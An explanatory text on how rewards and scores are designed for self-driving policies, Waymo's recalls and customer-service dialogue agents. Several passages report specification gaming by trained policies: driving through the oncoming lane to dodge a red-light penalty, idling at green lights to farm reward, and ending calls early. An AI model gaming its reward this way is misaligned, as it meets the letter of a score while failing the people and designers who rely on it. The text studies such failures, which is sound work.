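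Gigaflow's collision penalty has a slightly different form, −(α + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in m/s and α is drawn from 0 to 3. Reaching a waypoint earns 1, so even with α = 0, a collision at 10 m/s cancels the reward for one waypoint. In the Tartu version, C multiplies the whole penalty, so a car that draws C = 0 gets no penalty for collisions.

Some of a car's preferences come from the learning method, not from the listed terms. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. In Gigaflow, each step of 0.3 seconds multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.999. Suppose a car is at a red light and its expected future rewards are worth 4. Waiting 10 seconds reduces that value by about 0.13, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.72. If the penalty for running the light is 0.5, the car gets a higher score by waiting at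 the 10-second light and running the one-minute light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less. In tests, the policy also waited at much longer lights.

The full training run covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then set the weights to favour cautious driving and reduced the random disturbances. The cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). This figure is not comparable with human crash rates, because all the traffic was copies of the same cautious policy in a simulator. Later simulators have built on the approach. *Pictura* (2026) also gives each car its own weights as input, and *SHRED* (2026) uses separate rewards for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

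### What broke at lights, stop signs and crossings

Sisask and colleagues tested their policy in CARLA with every penalty weight at its maximum. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. Their better-studied model scored between 17 and 29 on three sets of routes, while Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99 on the same sets. They watched recordings of the infractions to find out why.

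About 84% of the 110 red-light violations inspected came from a mismatch between the two simulators. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched a red stop line. In CARLA, a car also commits a violation if it has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. Training had not penalized this.

In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across only the lane entering the intersection, so the car moved into the oncoming lane and passed the light without a red-light penalty. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that meets the literal rules of a score but defeats its purpose. At the highest weights, the penalty for crossing the line is 1, whereas the penalty for facing the wrong way for two seconds would be about 0.5. Sisask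 and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

A policy will not necessarily use a loophole in its score. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled and penalised red lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few of them. They don't have an explanation. Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger, and it trained on far more driving and on CARLA's own maps.

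At stop signs, the problem was a missing term. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues included no penalty for failing to stop. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to, so it would have been driving correctly at a give-way sign.
- In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
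- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

They also set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who should go first. A score that penalises only collisions does not reward them for following the human priority rule.

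That works among copies of the same policy but could be dangerous among people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that cars trained only against each other can develop effective but "alien" conventions, so they add a little human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) instead adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. Sisask and colleagues are also considering human data, partly because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line.

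The reward had no term for letting pedestrians cross, and the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In a weighted sum, enough progress can make up for almost any fault. Jaeger and colleagues tried to avoid this with CaRL, a driving system whose reward for each step is:

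reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. The factor for speeding falls steadily from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it. If a car covers 0.1% of the route while driving 4 km/h too fast, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points. If it is also within a second of a collision at current speeds, another factor of 0.5 reduces this to 0.025 and continues to apply for the next 50 seconds. Driving on the wrong side of the road has a factor of 0, so progress made there earns nothing.

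Major infractions, including collisions, leaving the road, and running a red light or stop sign, end the run. T is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or a red light, and 0 otherwise. A crash lowers the score mostly because the car can no longer complete the rest of the route.

The number of points lost therefore depends on when the crash happens. A collision after 10% of the route loses up to 91 points, but one after 99% loses at most 2. Jaeger and colleagues ran into a similar problem in nuPlan, where each scene lasts 15 seconds and a car can finish its route early. After finishing, the car had no more points to lose, and the policies drove aggressively. They solved this by giving 60 of the 100 points for getting through the full 15 seconds, spread evenly over the steps.

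Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL with Roach, a 2021 system whose reward adds up several terms. At each step, Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with those recommended by a set of hand-written rules. At a red light the recommended speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than they stay green. When they trained a policy on this reward, it sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green. It lost a few seconds of speed reward, but collected more once the light turned red again, with no risk of a crash.

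Many of the policies stopped doing this later in training, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red light. The car does this because, like the boat circling in its lagoon, it can collect the reward repeatedly. CaRL's reward removes this loophole, because a car can complete each part of the route only once.

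The simpler reward was not easier to learn from at first. The training algorithm averages over a batch of examples each time it adjusts the policy, and the results depended heavily on the batch size. The table gives average CARLA driving scores.

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The larger batches let many simulators collect experience in parallel, but with them the Roach-trained policy got stuck not driving at all on many routes. A parked car scores well on position and direction and poorly only on speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more examples reduces the random variation that might otherwise move a policy out of such a habit. With batches of 16,384 and 30 times as much training data, CaRL reached a score of 64. A system of hand-written rules scored 73, although it had advance information about upcoming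 hazards.

Jaeger and colleagues attribute Roach's collapse to trade-offs between added terms. Gigaflow is strong evidence against a general rule, because its policy drove well with a sum of nine terms and batches of 256,000. Roach's terms, which reward a car for standing still, seem a likelier cause than addition itself. CaRL's own best nuPlan result also came from adding terms. When Jaeger and colleagues copied nuPlan's weights into the reward and doubled the training, the score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. They don't recommend this in general, because in CARLA a car could get the points for speed, comfort and avoiding collisions by staying parked.

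### Scores from human raters

Designers can ask people to judge driving instead of writing a formula for it. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter, for Waymo, a driverless taxi company. For some of the recordings, trained raters picked the moment when the car had to make a decision, chose three possible paths for the next five seconds and scored each from 0 to 10.

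Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when a path has several faults. These deductions are also weights, so a safety fault nominally counts as much as a breach of traffic law or two instances of unnecessary braking. A path whose only fault is a safety violation would score 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. The scheme therefore relies on raters to notice further faults and use their discretion.

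Raters can't score every path that a new system might plan, so the "rater feedback score" compares the plan with the three they did score. A plan that stays close enough to a rated path gets that path's score. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(x − 1), for x above 1

Here x is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed, measured in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. At normal road speeds, the plan is allowed to be 1 metre to the side and 4 metres forwards or backwards after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Suppose a path is rated 10 and a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of it at both times. The plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2 at three seconds and the full 10 at five seconds, when it is within the allowance. If neither of the other paths gives a better match, the final score is the average, about 6.6.

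No plan can score below 4. A plan that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, and so does one that closely follows a path rated 2. Although the score can separate good plans from mediocre ones, it can't distinguish a bad plan from a disastrous one. It is also based only on a five-second plan, with no simulation of what would happen if the car carried it out.

The older alternative measures a plan's average distance from the path the recorded driver took. It penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver passed it on the right, even if both were safe. Across 19 systems, Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between this distance and the rater feedback score. They also compared two similar systems that used reinforcement learning. Poutine, which trained on the rater feedback score, got 7.99, while AutoVLA, which trained on distance, got 7.56. Xu and colleagues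 attribute the difference to the choice of reward, but the two systems also learned from different driving data.

### What Waymo discloses

Waymo uses a trained model to judge driving on a much larger scale. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems: a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that creates traffic for it to practise in, and a Critic that evaluates the result. The Driver learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, receiving "rewards or penalties" for its actions. The Critic also searches recordings from real roads for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the Driver on them and tests the new version in simulation before deploying it.

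The Critic evaluates much the same qualities as the Tartu reward and the human raters. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* mentions safety, traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes. Waymo uses a separate Critic so that the Driver does not risk "grading its own homework." But the separation is only partial, because Waymo adapts the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. The Driver and the Critic could both miss a hazard that this model fails to recognise.

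Neither account includes a formula or any weights. Companies with driverless cars on public roads do not publish their weights. Outsiders can work out that the most cautious Tartu car's penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is at least eight waypoints, but not how much delay a Waymo car would accept to avoid a given risk of hitting someone.

Waymo says it supplements the learned score with a separate onboard safety system, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a similar check on its planner's candidate paths. Such a check works more like a priority order than a weighted sum, because no saving in time or gain in comfort can make up for failing it.

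## What should a self-driving car do when its goals conflict?

A car facing a stopped school bus has a reason to wait, because children may be crossing, and a reason to go, because traffic is building up behind it. A designer can settle such conflicts with a weighted sum, which gives every rule a finite weight, so enough delay can justify breaking any of them. The main alternative is a priority order, in which no gain on a lower rule makes up for a loss on a higher one.

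Suppose a self-driving car loses 10 points for passing a school bus with its red lights flashing and 2 points for each second it blocks traffic. If the bus will be ready to leave in four seconds, the car waits and loses 8 points, but if the bus needs six seconds, waiting would lose 12, so the car passes it. Raising the penalty for passing to 1,000 points makes the car wait longer, but it will still pass any bus that would hold it up for more than 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes.

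A car that ranks stopping for a school bus above its other goals will wait no matter how long the queue behind it grows. If an electrical fault leaves the bus's lights flashing, the car will never go, whereas a human driver would eventually get out and ask what was wrong.

A strict priority order also has trouble with risk. Every drive carries some risk of hitting a person, and a parked car carries almost none. If the top rule is to minimise that risk, the car should stay parked, because arriving on time matters only when two plans are equally safe. (Such an order violates the continuity axiom, so it may have no utility function.) A usable priority order therefore needs a level of risk at which the top rule counts as satisfied, and choosing that level is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight.

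### How a rulebook compares two drives

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues turned the priority order into a formal method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, part of the car-parts group Aptiv.

In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that gives each trajectory x a violation score r(x). The score is 0 if the car fully complies and rises with the severity of the violation. The trajectory includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car's.

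The scores matter because a car sometimes has to break a rule, and should then break it as little as possible. If any speeding at all scores 1, a car already over the speed limit has no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. On the second measure, if the limit is 45 km/h, four seconds of speeding with a peak of 50 km/h scores 4 × 5 = 20, and two seconds with a peak of 60 km/h scores 2 × 15 = 30. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the energy the crash transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still has a reason to brake.

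The designers then rank the rules. The ranking is a pre-order, which means that it must be transitive but can contain ties and gaps. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if the following holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, wherever x does worse than y, x must do better on something more important.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible trajectories. A 1 in the table means the trajectory breaks the rule.

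| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes or stops too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c: cross the line to get past | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Avoiding blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance are in between, with no ranking between the two. Trajectory c is worse than a on lane-keeping and length, but it is better on blockage, which outranks both, so c beats a. Trajectory c also beats d, which differs only in being longer.

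Neither b nor c beats the other, because squeezing past (b) breaks the clearance rule, crossing the line (c) breaks the lane-keeping rule, and the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules. The planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a specification should leave open the details that nobody cares about. A designer who does care can rank clearance above lane-keeping, which gives the order c, d, b, a from best to worst, or choose the opposite ranking, which gives b, c, d, a. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and the planned path crossed the line when clearance ranked higher and stayed in the lane when lane-keeping did.

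Designers can refine a rulebook by filling in a missing ranking, adding a new rule at the bottom, or merging rules of equal rank into one score. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Adding a rule anywhere other than the bottom could reverse one.

A rulebook can use both methods, because the merged score can be a weighted sum. In one test, the car had to change lanes near an intersection, with a stationary vehicle in the way. Censi and colleagues added a penalty for changing lanes late to a penalty for turning sharply, and the planned path depended on the weight they gave the turning penalty. But the rule against getting blocked ranked above this sum, so the car could not stay behind the vehicle just to reduce the two penalties.

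### A harder crash with less blame

The effect of a strict ranking is easiest to see when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues made a test car's planner register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One was in the car's own lane, going the wrong way, and the other was in the opposite lane. The test car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision in either lane.

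With a single collision rule, scored by the car's speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, making it more important to avoid collisions that are the car's own fault than collisions that someone else causes. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle going the wrong way, at a higher speed than under the single rule.

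A priority order doesn't limit this exchange. Under the split rule, a gentle collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than a violent one that isn't. A designer who objects can put a rule about injury above both. Censi and colleagues place human safety at the top of their sample ranking for an autonomous taxi. They consider almost every other priority open to debate, and argue that rankings that affect safety and liability should come from regulation after public discussion, not from engineers.

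### What a strict order costs the planner

NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. NuTonomy's developers filled the remaining gaps in the ranking before the planner ran. The planner then searched a graph of possible paths for the one that violated the rules least. Censi and colleagues did not address how to do this search efficiently.

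Gaps in the ranking can force the planner to store more paths. With a weighted sum, a planner can keep one running total for each path and discard all but the best path to a given situation. With a complete ranking, it can do the same using a list of scores for each path, comparing two lists from the top down, as a dictionary orders words. If the ranking has gaps, two paths to the same situation may each be better on a different rule, and the planner has to keep both. With two such choices at each of 20 obstacles, it could have to store as many as 2²⁰ paths, about a million.

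A designer can also imitate a complete ranking with weights, much as Shannon did in chess by making the king worth more than all other pieces combined. If the car either keeps or breaks each rule, the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on make every rule outweigh all rules below it. With 15 rules, the top weight is 16,384. With 200 separately ranked rules, it has 60 digits. An ordinary computer number holds only about 16 significant digits, so the lowest rules would disappear from the sum. This method also fails for a score that can grow without limit, such as waiting time.

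Weights that imitate a strict order behave differently from it when outcomes are uncertain. With 15 rules, a 1-in-20,000 chance of breaking the top rule carries an expected penalty of 16,384 / 20,000 ≈ 0.82, which is less than the penalty of 1 for certainly breaking the bottom rule. A car using the weights would therefore accept a small safety risk for the sake of comfort, which a strict order would never allow. This isn't obviously a fault, because a car that refused every such exchange would have no reason to drive.

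### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 driverless vehicles because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then moved off too early. In Texas, where many of the incidents happened, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus displays its flashing red lights and stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a conflict between waiting for a stopped school bus and keeping out of the way of other vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until Waymo released software on 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.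 The system then sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

The first event Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

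The new software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. Waymo could have restored the old prediction method instead, but then any later change in the predictions might have brought the behaviour back. With the right priority, a mistaken estimate that the car is in the way does much less harm.

A flawed priority can therefore have no effect on the car's behavior until the system's estimates change. Using the invented penalties from earlier, suppose a bus will be stopped for 20 seconds, and the penalty of 2 points a second applies only if the car is blocking someone. If the car's software puts the chance of that at 10%, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × 20 × 2 = 4 points. The penalty for passing is 10 points, so the car waits. If new software puts the chance at 50%, the expected penalty for waiting is 20 points and the car passes, even though the 2-point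 and 10-point penalties haven't changed.

The same can happen with a priority order. Suppose "get out of a bus's way" is mistakenly ranked above "stay stopped for its lights". The mistake has no effect until the software estimates that the stopped car is in the bus's way, because only then do both rules apply. Tests of the old software, which never made that estimate, would not reveal the mistake, and a test of the new prediction method on its own might not either.

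These examples model the behaviour, not Waymo's code. Waymo writes in the filing that the system "reasoned" that it should proceed and that the repaired version does not "prioritize" moving. A ranked list of rules, a weighted sum or a trained neural network could all fit that description.

NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, which opened an investigation in October 2025, describes a Waymo car that drove past the whole left side of a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that mileage, even a rare conflict between two rules will happen repeatedly.

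Austin's school district asked Waymo to adopt a simpler safeguard and stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had agreed. Keeping the cars off the road at those times avoids the conflict whatever the software's priorities are, but it also leaves riders without service.

### Right priorities, wrong facts

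The violations continued after the repair. By mid-January 2026, the Austin district had counted 24, the latest two days before its statement, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

At least one of these had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and there were no crashes.

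One can separate a fault of priority from a fault of perception or advice by asking whether the car's action would have been right if its picture of the situation had been true. In the fault that Waymo recalled, the system determined that the car was in the way of a bus or another priority vehicle. The car should have stayed put even if that had been true, so the priority was wrong. On 12 January, the remote agent had told the car that the bus had no active signals. Driving on would have been fine if that had been true, and a perfect ranking of the rules would not have helped, because the rule about school buses did not seem to apply.

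A designer still has to decide how far the car should trust such an answer. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a car's sensors indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that remote agents give a wrong answer once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%. If the penalty for passing an active bus is 10 points, the expected penalty for driving on is about 0.8, less than the penalty for blocking traffic for half a second, so the car drives on. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the expected penalty is about 83, and the car would wait 40 seconds rather than pass. Under a strict order that tolerates no chance of passing an active bus, the car would wait whatever the agent answered, so there would be no point in asking.

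On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the November 2025 repair was adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

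We can't tell from the number of later incidents whether the change of priority worked. The repair may have been incomplete, or it may have fixed one fault while others, such as bad advice, kept producing the same visible result. NHTSA is also trying to establish the causes. The next repair depends on the cause, because giving the school-bus rule higher priority wouldn't correct a wrong answer from a remote agent.

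### Construction zones and closed lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered freeway construction zones at speed because the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The "and/or" covers two groups of events. In Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs on six occasions because they did not recognise them, which is a fault of perception. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo gives both explanations for this second group and does not say how many cars each one applies to.

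If the priority was wrong in the Bay Area, the conflict was between two kinds of danger. A car that enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard breaks one safety rule to follow another. The designer can't resolve that conflict just by putting safety above convenience, and also has to rank the hazards or score each one by how likely and how serious a crash would be.

Waymo's fix addressed both possible causes. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, which limits the harm from either fault. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

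The description of a May 2026 recall fits both types of fault. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car may have underestimated the water's depth or given too little weight to the danger.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the freeway problem recurred in the autumn, when Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The recall that followed, 26E086, appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

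Waymo says this fault may, in unusual circumstances, cause a car to enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. From that description, the cause could be a wrong priority, a failure to recognise the closure, or both. As of late November, Waymo was still working on a repair. Rivers also reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The fault doesn't contradict that claim, because a car can have an excellent average score over millions of ordinary miles and still repeatedly make the same mistake in a rare situation.

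Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker is directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

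An officer's signals override the traffic lights, so any ranking must place them higher. But the ranking doesn't specify how long an instruction lasts once the officer is out of sight. Hogan also notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. The car has to identify who is signaling before it can apply the rule.

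## How is a customer-service conversation scored?

The result of a game is known as soon as it ends, but a customer-service conversation can end politely without anyone at the firm knowing whether it solved the customer's problem. A customer who asked about a missing refund, for example, might not know until the following week whether the money arrived. The firm mostly has indirect evidence, such as the length of the conversation, changes to the account, a transfer to a human, or another call from the same person a few days later.

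Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) make the same contrast with games in *Learning from Real Users*, and point out that a conversation is hard to judge without knowing what the user wanted. They counted a conversation as a success if the system gave all the information the user asked for, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city.

Real customers have no set task to check a conversation against, so researchers often pay people to carry out one. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system suggested a restaurant and gave the number, and the user said goodbye without asking for the address. The conversation failed when checked against the task, but the user rated it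 a success. In the group's experience, paid users stray from the task like this at least 20% of the time.

### Satisfaction as success minus costs

In the 1990s, researchers compared two telephone systems that gave train times. The first, Agent A, asked callers to confirm each detail with a yes or no. Agent B repeated the details in its next question and relied on callers to object if it had misheard. Agent A got more details right, but its conversations were about twice as long. Someone had to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the extra time before either system could be called better.

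Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed a way to do this in *PARADISE* (1997). They scored a conversation as success minus weighted costs:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Success, κ, is the share of details that the agent and caller got right, corrected for guessing. If they got 79.5% right and would have got 7.9% right by chance, κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) ≈ 0.78. Each cᵢ is a quantity that lowers the score, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, so that quantities on different scales can be added together.

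To set the weights α and wᵢ, users rate their satisfaction after each conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings. In invented data for 16 users, the weight was 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs. The total number of utterances dropped out of the formula because it was highly correlated with the number of repairs. Agent A's success was 0.24 standard deviations above average, but its number of repairs was 0.69 standard deviations above average, at 27 per conversation against 10 for agent B. Agent A's score was therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44, lower than agent B's 0.44, even though agent A was more accurate.

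Asking users is a more principled way to set weights than the guesses behind most driving scores, but it makes satisfaction the only goal. The firm's costs for a conversation count only if they affect how the customer feels. Walker and colleagues also warned against reusing one system's weights in another, and noted that κ gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a slow one. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the fitted formula predicted satisfaction much better for some systems than for others, and did not distinguish between groups of users. Even so, *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) found that most evaluation studies followed it.

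### When giving up pays

To train a system by reinforcement learning, researchers needed a reward for every conversation, and many settled on a simpler formula. Su, Vandyke and colleagues used

return = 20 × success − N

where success is 1 or 0 and N is the number of turns, each made up of one utterance by the system and one by the user. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) used the same numbers for systems that found restaurants and hotels in San Francisco.

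The turn penalty encourages short conversations and also determines when a system should give up. Suppose a system can end the call at any time. The turns already used lower the score either way, so they don't affect the decision. If the system needs k more turns and has a probability p of success, continuing adds 20p − k to the score on average, while ending the call adds nothing. The system should therefore continue only if p is greater than k/20.

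| Further turns needed | Chance of success needed, at −1 per turn | At −0.5 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 10% | above 5% |
| 6 | above 30% | above 15% |
| 12 | above 60% | above 30% |
| 24 | never worth it | above 60% |

If a caller has an unusual request that the system has a 25% chance of resolving in six more turns, carrying on is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the system does better by hanging up. With half the penalty per turn, carrying on is worth 5 − 3 = 2, and the system keeps going. With the full penalty, solving one customer's problem is worth 20 turns of conversation. A problem solved on turn 25 therefore gives a return of −5, which is worse than the −1 for hanging up after the first turn.

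A real service would usually have a third option, transferring the caller to a human, but the formula has no term for it. If a designer added a reward of 8 for a transfer, the system should continue for six more turns only if 20p − 6 is more than 8, which means the chance of success, p, must be above 70%.

The formula still needs someone to say whether the conversation succeeded. Su, Vandyke and colleagues trained a neural network to predict this, using 18,000 conversations with simulated users whose goals were known. It was right more than 93% of the time on new simulated conversations. They then trained a system on 500 conversations with paid users, using the network's output as the reward. Users rated 89.5% of that system's conversations a success, compared with 84.9% for a system whose reward came from checking whether the assigned task was completed. Training the second system took about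 850 conversations, because the researchers threw out those where the user's rating didn't match the task check.

Su, Gašić and colleagues went further by training the judge on users' ratings as the conversations came in. Their system asked for a rating only when the judge's prediction was uncertain, and it allowed for possible errors in the ratings. In both cases, the judge's prediction is a proxy for success.

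### A price for vouchers

Newer agents, built on large language models, can also spend the firm's money. An agent that gives a voucher to everyone who complains may get good ratings at a cost the firm would never accept. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such results "false successes" in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. They work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and trained an agent to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food.

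Each turn of a conversation gets a score with three parts:

turn score = satisfaction + conduct − λ × voucher

Satisfaction is an outcome reward. A language model plays the customer, with a personality and a demand drawn from real complaints, and rates the conversation at the end. Every turn gets that rating as its satisfaction score. Conduct is a process reward, which judges each turn separately. Another language model checks the turn against principles on matters such as empathy and company rules, and gives 0 for breaking a principle, 0.5 for partly following it and 1 for following it fully. The conduct score is a weighted sum of these marks. The last part of the turn's score subtracts λ if the agent issues a voucher in that turn. The training method then compares each turn's score with the average.

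The designers did not choose λ. They chose a limit, that fewer than 30% of conversations should end up with a voucher, and let the training process find the penalty that would achieve it. After each training step k, it measures the error e, which is the current voucher rate minus the limit, and updates the penalty:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + K_P × eₖ + K_I × Σe + K_D × Δe

The result can't go below zero or above a set maximum. The first correction responds to the current error, e, the second to errors that have built up, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. If 45% of conversations include a voucher, e is 0.15 and the penalty tends to rise. If the rate drops to 20%, e is −0.10 and the penalty tends to fall.

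A voucher raises the score only if it raises the customer's satisfaction by more than the penalty, λ. Suppose a voucher would raise one customer's satisfaction by 0.3 and another's by 0.1. If λ is 0.05, giving both a voucher raises the score, but if λ is 0.2, only the first voucher does. Because the limit applies to the average over many conversations, it can't be written as a score for a single conversation, and whether a customer gets a voucher depends partly on how many others are asking for one.

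Gao and colleagues compared several versions of the reward on a small model with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts, adjusting penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Conduct only | 2.42 | 41.2% |

The agent trained only on conduct had the most logical conversations, but it was worse at satisfying customers. The version without a penalty gave more vouchers than the full version without making customers any happier, although the difference in satisfaction is not much larger than the variation between test runs. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 3.05 and gave vouchers in 27.5% of conversations. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025 with no training on this task, scored 1.91 and gave vouchers in 70%.

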